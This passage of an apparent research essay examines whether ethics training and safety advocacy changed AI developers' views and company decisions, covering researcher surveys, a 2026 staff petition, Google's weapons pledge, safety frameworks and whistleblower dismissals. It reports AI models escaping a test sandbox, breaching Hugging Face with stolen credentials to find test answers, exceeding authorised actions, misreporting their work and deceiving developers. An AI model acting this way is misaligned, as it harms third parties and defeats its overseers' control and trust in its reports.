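In these experiments, the largest effect on conduct at work came when a customer mentioned the bankers' oath, which reduced self-interested advice by about a third. Nobody checked whether the next customer also got better advice. The classes on meat reduced purchases by 7 to 18 per cent of their starting level for at least a few weeks. Harms's ethics training had no visible effect on bankers, and the experiment with the ACM's code didn't measure conduct.

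The interventions that worked each concerned one specific act that people could perform without anyone's permission. In the bank, the reminder also came just before the decision. Codes and most ethics courses give general guidance for a whole career, and people may not need a particular piece of it until years after they read it. An employer could close that gap by making the ethical question part of the work, for example by asking whoever approves a release to state in writing which safety tests it failed. Hospitals similarly got better results from Choosing Wisely when they built its advice into the software that doctors use to order tests.

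The best evidence of effects lasting years among practising professionals still comes from medical schools that restricted drug company gifts. Those schools had changed what students experienced every day, which is a much bigger intervention than a 50-minute class.

Nobody seems to have run a randomised test of whether a code, oath or course changes what professionals do when the right choice could cost them their jobs. A company willing to learn the answer could run a milder version by planting a realistic flaw in a safety report, giving some teams a reason to hurry, and seeing who speaks up.

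## What do AI developers believe about safety, and did advocates persuade them?

Nearly all the evidence on what AI developers believe concerns their stated values. Researchers, mostly at universities, have answered several large surveys. Staff at the leading companies have mainly expressed their views in petitions and public statements, and they sound much more worried than the surveyed researchers.

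### Surveys of researchers since 2016

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future), surveyed people who publish in top AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

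In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before the 2024 results were published, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says that the median for outcomes of this kind has never been below 5 per cent and was the same in 2016 as in 2023. If advocates had been persuading AI researchers in general between 2016 and 2023, the typical answer should have risen. The figures therefore show little sign of mass persuasion, although newcomers to the field may have diluted the effect, or people may have answered in round numbers that hide small shifts.

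Researchers did change their minds about how fast AI will advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for a 50% chance of AI that outperforms humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to answer such surveys, and only 15 per cent of those contacted in 2023 took part. Grace points out that the invitation did not mention risk and that AI Impacts paid people to respond. Her best reply is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so activists can't be producing the result. This also suggests that many researchers reached 5 per cent without much help from advocates, though some may write "5 per cent" when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule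 it out".

Few researchers name existential risk as their main worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies from mid-2024. Asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3 per cent of researchers gave an answer about existential risk, while 5.1 per cent named hype and 10.6 per cent named malicious use, the most common answer. Another 4 per cent named keeping AI under human control. Most researchers, 87 per cent, thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

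These answers are compatible with the ones AI Impacts collected. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction can reasonably worry more about misinformation, which they may consider certain. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain they are. Grace objects to the low response rate of O'Donovan's survey. The published rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the replies in the analysis came from about 4 per cent of those invited.

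All of these surveys predate the events of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a panel questioned in April and May 2026 had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months, though a large impact isn't necessarily a dangerous one.

The surveys also reach few of the people who build the most capable models. Of O'Donovan's respondents, 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts on AI risk, and of the 227 who stated their type of employer, nine worked at a frontier company. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has invited staff at six large developers to take an anonymous survey and promises a report. The survey questions are mostly about how staff raise concerns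 and what stops them from doing so.

### A small experiment in persuasion

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether reading advocates' arguments changes experts' minds. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short passage, and rated the statements again.

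Before the reading, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since an engineer can think the public exaggerates the danger of bridge collapses and still expect other engineers to worry about them. However, the overlap shows that agreeing that researchers should be concerned implies little commitment. Only 17 per cent thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

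Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. The first was a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The second came from Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, and the third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, the control, was a news article about preventing the malicious use of AI that did not mention extinction. Participants who read the warnings became slightly more concerned on average, but the change could have been due to chance. Participants responded most favourably to Russell's passage.

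The experiment was too small to detect ordinary persuasion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that size, a simple comparison of answers after the reading would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, the gap between "neutral" and "agree", and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Comparing each person's answers before and after does somewhat better. But if a passage moved one reader in ten by one point, a simple comparison would need more than 2,000 people per group to detect it reliably. Field's result is therefore evidence against large shifts in opinion after five minutes of reading, which few advocates expect. It doesn't show whether years of conversation with worried colleagues have any effect.

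Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried. For example, people who knew more about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. Most people (63 per cent) knew nothing about the idea or little more than its name. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, in which case teaching would help. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field assigned readings at random, which could have separated these explanations in a larger study.

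If the 111 respondents were a random sample, the 77 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about eight points, which is small enough to establish a majority. The larger uncertainty comes from the 90 per cent who didn't reply. The survey can't support conclusions about AI companies, because only 16 per cent of respondents, fewer than 20 people, worked in industry. Those industry respondents were somewhat more inclined than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated.

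### What company staff have signed

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not specify how to reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the signers.

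Two months earlier, more than 30,000 people had signed a letter asking every lab for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best. The signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, according to Gizmodo. No lab stopped, and Musk soon founded an AI company of his own.

Staff at the AI companies organised around a much milder request in Pacing the Frontier, a statement published on 28 July 2026. According to the statement, the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. The signers see a real risk that models will then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They want the option to slow down, but write that competition discourages any one company or country from doing so alone. They therefore ask the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately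 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The site listed 1,171 signers at one count, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

In the 2023 letter, mostly outsiders demanded that the companies stop at once, whereas in 2026 the companies' own staff asked a government to prepare for a slowdown that might never be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the 2026 signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

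The letter's mild wording attracted signers who disagree with one another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the competition a deadly race that people must coordinate to slow down, while another OpenAI signer opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an advocacy and research group, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but thought the organisers were right to choose it because it won more signatures. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone is uneasy about speed, but weak evidence that they expect a catastrophe.

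Mowshowitz also quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the first evening by the number of employees on LinkedIn. By his count, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google. These rates are rough. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts Anthropic's share at nearly a quarter, evidently because it assumes a much smaller workforce. Many who hadn't signed may not yet have heard of the statement.

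Signing was easy at Anthropic, where the chief executive also signed, and some employees may have felt pressure to join him. It took more courage at Meta, whose chief executive publicly opposed the petition's position, so the 63 signatures from Meta in Huxiu's count are probably better evidence of conviction than the 533 from Anthropic. A copy of the list that the user akrolsmir saved on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. Even so, petitioners can ask for a slowdown without giving up pay or delaying a release.

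Some employees have since spoken more bluntly. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with a colleague who had resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI poses a lethal danger (Fortune, 2026). His job is to study that danger, so his views may not be typical of the company's engineers.

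### Do the companies gain from the alarm?

On the day the statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an article in the Wall Street Journal objecting to talk of doom. According to Huxiu, he argued that the dangerous belief is that AI is safe only if power over it is extremely concentrated. This objection is serious because whoever sets the pace of AI development would have great power over everyone who uses or builds it, and the signers did not say who that should be or what would trigger a slowdown. Zuckerberg also has a commercial interest. Days earlier, Meta had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and which would be hard to bring under this kind of control.

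Other critics accuse the leading firms of wanting rules that protect their lead. Huxiu quotes a commenter who noticed that the call for a slowdown came just after Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had topped the rankings. The accusation has some support. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, which is unusual for an employee protest. His position has also shifted. In 2023 he urged senators to require federal licences for AI. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, and by July 2026 he was discussing with the White House the need to slow down. He may have been equally worried throughout and changed his mind about the remedy, but his public statements alone are a poor guide to his values.

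Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on its design. A limit on only the most advanced models would let rivals catch up, while one that also applied to rivals could keep the current leaders ahead. The signers did not specify which kind of limit they wanted. Self-interest also does little to explain why people at Meta signed, or why John Schulman signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a younger competitor.

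Alarm about AI can also hurt the companies that build it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes "safety-washing", in which executives warn of catastrophe and then present their own company as the responsible one to build the technology. But it also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's promise than for claims about its downsides. If a company discourages its staff from publishing bad news, it is unlikely to be the source of their private fears.

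Many researchers sincerely think the risks are overstated. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in an AI Impacts survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and drew attention away from more urgent harms. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility. Both can be right, because a survey can show that some experts are worried without showing that they have good reasons.

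### The breach and the models behind it

A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. According to Nolan, they found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

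The breach can't have started the movement, because Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an international body in mid-July, both before OpenAI disclosed the breach. But it surely led some people to sign, and the researcher who left Anthropic in September thought such incidents had made agreements on pacing more achievable. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he still believed the United States was not on course to prevent a global race.

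The models' existing capabilities explain those earlier calls better. In June Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code, and its warning was about AI that builds its own successors. Several signers of the July statement gave similar reasons. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years measuring AI capabilities at Google, wrote that the recent pace "has been a shock". This also explains the similar timing across rival companies with very different cultures, since all their staff were watching the same progress.

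People's accounts of why they changed their minds aren't always reliable. The doctors surveyed about cancer credited clinical experience for opposite policies. The AI Impacts surveys also fit this explanation poorly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers brought their forecasts of human-level AI forward by 13 years, yet their median estimate of the risk stayed near 5 per cent, so better models evidently don't alarm everyone who sees them. Company staff in 2026 had seen far more than academics had in 2023, which may be why they reacted differently.

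### Persuaded, or selected?

Selection could explain much of the difference between companies. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so worried people have more reason to apply there than unworried people do. That alone might explain why its employees signed at about five times the rate of Google's, but so might the chief executive's endorsement or the influence of worried colleagues on new recruits. Surveying the same employees repeatedly could separate these causes, but nobody has published such a survey.

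The hiring routes make selection a plausible explanation. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with AI safety mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the programme is now nearly as hard to enter as Harvard. A small circle of donors, most with ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), funds MATS and much of the other training. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors, is also Transformer's main funder. Staff move among the donors, nonprofits and AI companies, and many are friends or partners. Transformer warns that people in such a small world can mistake groupthink for truth.

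But selection by mentors doesn't explain the rise in MATS applications, because people apply before mentors choose. Either more young people had become worried about AI or more had noticed that the field offered money and jobs. Audiences also select themselves. Attendees surveyed before a public event on AI risk at Harvard put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about 50 per cent on average, so advocates at such events may be speaking mostly to people who are already persuaded.

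The best evidence that advocates persuaded AI developers comes from a few people who took up the subject many years ago. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI 25 years ago and wrote at length about AI that improves itself beyond human control. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers say his writings, including a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, shaped their decision to enter the field. Most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until recently. The other explanations hardly apply to these early converts, because there were no alarming models or breaches to react to and they had little money to gain.

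Advocates therefore probably persuaded a small group directly, and that group then built the institutions that recruit and train others. There is little sign that they changed the average AI researcher's views, and the wider alarm of 2026 came more from what the models did. But like the bioethicists of the 1970s, the advocates had an explanation of the problem ready when events made people look for one. The July statement's central worry, that AI research will become automated and outrun human control, is the one Yudkowsky had been writing about for years. Without him and his readers, employees shaken by the Hugging Face breach might have asked only for better security.

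## Does developers' concern change what AI companies do?

A company can let its staff sign a petition without giving anything up. Its own decisions are better evidence of whether their concern changes what it does, especially decisions to turn down a contract or hold back a model it could have sold. Google has the longest history of such decisions, because its staff won a concession in 2018 that the company later took back.

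### Google's pledge on weapons

In early 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported dozens of resignations. Google let the contract expire in March 2019.

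In June 2018 Google also published a list of AI applications it would not pursue: weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with armed forces on such things as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google could have argued that the "principal purpose" wording permitted Maven, since software that labels objects in a video has many uses.

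The protest changed what Google did, but it didn't end Maven, because the software company Palantir took over the work. The Pentagon had found a substitute just as easily when psychiatrists withdrew from interrogations. Google also gave up very little revenue, since the contract was worth a few million dollars and its parent company took in more than $130 billion that year.

The pledge stood for more than six and a half years. During that time Google moved back towards military work, and in December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. On 4 February 2025 it removed the passages on weapons and surveillance. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis co-wrote a blog post that cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

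In April 2026 more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Google to refuse classified military work. They argued that Google can't see what anyone does with its models on a classified network, so it couldn't enforce any limits. Google signed a deal anyway, letting the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". The contract says nobody should use them for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. But according to experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

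The second letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, or about half of 1 per cent of Google's staff. Between 4 and 5 per cent had signed the first letter in 2018, when the workforce was roughly half the size. The lower share doesn't prove that employees care less about weapons. Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues didn't know about the letter. A third of the early signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. A former engineer who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened employees' position, and that companies now hope AI will replace some of them.

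The pledge passed the easier tests of durability by outlasting the campaign and the departure of some of its supporters. But Google dropped it once military AI had become a large market that its rivals were entering.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic had refused the same "any lawful purpose" terms earlier in 2026, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic went to court. This is probably the clearest case of an AI company sacrificing a lot for a principle.

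It is hard to tell whether staff concern led to Anthropic's position. The company's founders still run it and hold views similar to those of many employees, so they may not have needed pressure from staff. About 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, but both companies made deals with the Pentagon.

OpenAI signed its deal within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior person resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The protesters did not stop the deal, but they seem to have improved its terms, since Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI's published wording gave some guarantee against surveillance that Google's lacked. Customers may have worried Altman more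 than his staff did.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

The main AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect against them.

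In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. In doing so it kept an earlier promise, even though the safeguards took engineering work and annoyed some customers. But shortly beforehand Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that came with those safeguards, so that its security no longer had to withstand some attempts by its own employees to steal the model.

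In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy more thoroughly. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped its most demanding commitment, the original promise to stop whenever its own safeguards fell short. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The new version also added regular public reports on risk.

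OpenAI had allowed for the same argument in April 2025, when its revised Preparedness Framework let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. Google DeepMind moved the other way that September, when it extended its framework to cover models that might manipulate people or resist being shut down, though adding a danger to watch for is easier than promising to stop.

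The state laws that enforce these frameworks still let a company change its own framework. In California, it must publish and explain any major change within 30 days. A company can therefore drop a promise if it is willing to do so publicly.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it did only what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

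The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but thinks it is negligent to leave such decisions to any private company, since its rivals have strong reasons to take advantage of the delay.

The decision shows that a failed safety test can stop a release, whereas the engineers at Morton Thiokol could not stop the Challenger launch. It is weaker evidence that developers' values were the reason, because a company that cared only about money might have made the same choice. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is also a bad product, since businesses can't trust it with their files. By late September OpenAI had also spent two months under scrutiny over the Hugging Face breach, and investors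 had begun to react badly to news about unsafe models.

OpenAI's standard was also partly relative. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and sent them malicious code. The institute could publish these findings but had no power to take the model off the market.

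The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. That same month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A better test of OpenAI's values would be a model that customers like and that endangers only other people, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

### Letting outsiders in

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate for six days. METR called its report a "brief independent investigation". In a press release, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the investigation was too limited and that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

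On 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said the same month that it would let outsiders such as METR check its safety practices and assess its models. Less than three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI fired the researcher who had been METR's technical contact for the breach. A week later he and two colleagues were still urging OpenAI to follow through on the promise, though his dismissal doesn't prove that the company had abandoned it.

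### What it costs to speak up

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that companies know a great deal about the risks of their models but have little duty to share what they know, so staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

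The signers asked companies for four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking back money or shares that staff had already earned
- to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

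Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. The four who were still there all signed anonymously, and only one current employee of any company gave his name. They had reason to be cautious, because OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' vested shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024, after journalists exposed it. Other whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's secrecy agreements, and Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, then raised the agreements in a letter to Altman.

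Internal warnings can also fail without anyone being punished. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Casar and 19 other House Democrats gave this account in a letter to Altman on 29 October, citing the New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter.

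On the day of that letter, OpenAI said its new monitoring system had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the breach. Catching a known intrusion is easier than catching a new one, but the result suggests that the two employees had asked for the right thing. The company seems to have provided it after the breach, much as BART improved its train controls after its accident.

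Employees can also leave. On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public post. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that staff at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

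Like Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, largely agreed with the researcher who resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports Marks's observation that senior employees are more worried than junior ones. In his view, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors explain why the companies carry on anyway. If he is right, persuading more of Anthropic's staff would change little, since the people with the most power there are already the most worried.

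### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all of whom worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's contact, Balesni had also worked on the breach investigation, and Wang says she coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's Associated Press story (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Constantin describes reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

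In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never knowingly went beyond their jobs and did not leak a story about OpenAI's new models to the press. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access once she no longer needed it. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. A guard then walked him out of the building, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

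The two accounts agree more than they seem to. The letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, so he did share some company material with outsiders. The accounts differ on whether the remaining material was sensitive and whether he had permission to share it. Disappearing messages don't settle this, because many people use them routinely, but they would also hide a leak. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages or the policies.

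OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also shared material with outside researchers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said this was normal at the company, and several dozen former colleagues agreed. In both cases employees relied on customs that the company could later interpret differently. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would protect both its secrets and its researchers.

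Even if OpenAI fired the three researchers for good reason, their colleagues may become more cautious. The researchers wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They know this only from what they have heard, but 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition, and each can see that an expert working on an approved investigation lost his job over how he did it. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to reply by 13 November.

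### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written to protect AI developers who report danger. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

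If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report internally, which is part of what the thirteen signers had asked companies to do voluntarily.

The law probably doesn't help the three researchers, because METR and Redwood are private organisations. Bullock said online that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to such groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The case for his view is that a company could hardly keep a secret if any employee could share it with an outside group of their choice. The case against it is that regulators have few people who can understand a frontier model, while METR has many. As a compromise, the state could approve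 particular evaluators to receive disclosures.

Federal law protects people who report particular offences, such as securities fraud, but many AI dangers break no law. Senator Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI workers who report such dangers, though Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. A whistleblower law could have protected the two OpenAI employees who gave the warnings about monitoring, but it would not have forced the company's executives to act on them.

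### Is it legal to slow down together?

If competition stops worried companies from slowing down, the obvious remedy is for them to agree to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for a slowdown already amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

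The subscribers have a hard case to make, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements, and several chief executives saying similar things in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything. Each company may lawfully slow down alone, even if it hopes others will follow. But if a court found an agreement to limit competition, the companies couldn't defend it on grounds of safety, because of the engineers' case of 1978.

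The risk extends to narrower safety work. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people check it for signs of misbehavior. Balesni was working on commitments between companies not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. If such models turned out to be faster or cheaper, a promise among rivals not to build them could look a lot like a restraint of trade. The companies' lawyers therefore have reason to be nervous, even if safety researchers see the promise as an obvious precaution.

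Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety with each other. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most of the antitrust experts it questioned opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An exemption could help the leading companies keep out competitors in the name of safety. Guidance is easier to limit and withdraw, but a regulator's promise not to sue doesn't stop customers from suing, and only Congress could fully block those suits.

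### Staff against competitors and investors

AI developers have influence over their companies because so few people can do their work, but they may use it to protect their company or their savings. The best evidence of this influence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and he was back within five days. The staff were opposing a board whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than its profits, and they also stood to lose a planned sale of their shares.

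Nobody has organised a threat on that scale over safety. A single resignation is much weaker, since a company can replace one researcher, perhaps with someone less worried. Leaving is also expensive. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was also planning to list.

Anthropic's October filing gives public shareholders almost no say in how the company is run, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Its founders could therefore probably delay a model without fear of being voted out. But they would still need customers and enormous sums for computing, and they could lose both to a rival that didn't delay.

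Competition therefore seems to explain more of these decisions than staff concern does. Google's leaders cited it when they dropped the weapons pledge, Anthropic cited it when it gave up its promise to pause, and OpenAI planned for it. Developers have had more success when the company gave up little by conceding, as in 2018, or when customers, journalists or investigators were pressing for the same thing. Developers also run the tests and write the reports that those outsiders rely on. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only because someone had measured how often it deceived people, and a company with no worried employees might not have measured this.

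## Can concern for the welfare of AI systems spread in the same way?

Advocates of AI safety can appeal to developers' self-interest, since a catastrophe would harm developers too, but advocates of AI welfare have to ask developers to care about interests that AI systems may not have. Even if AI systems do have interests, they can't vote or sue to protect them, and their complaints are poor evidence because developers train them how to talk about themselves. Laboratory animals are the nearest precedent, because they also depend entirely on people to object for them and scientists use them in very large numbers.

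### Animals in the laboratory

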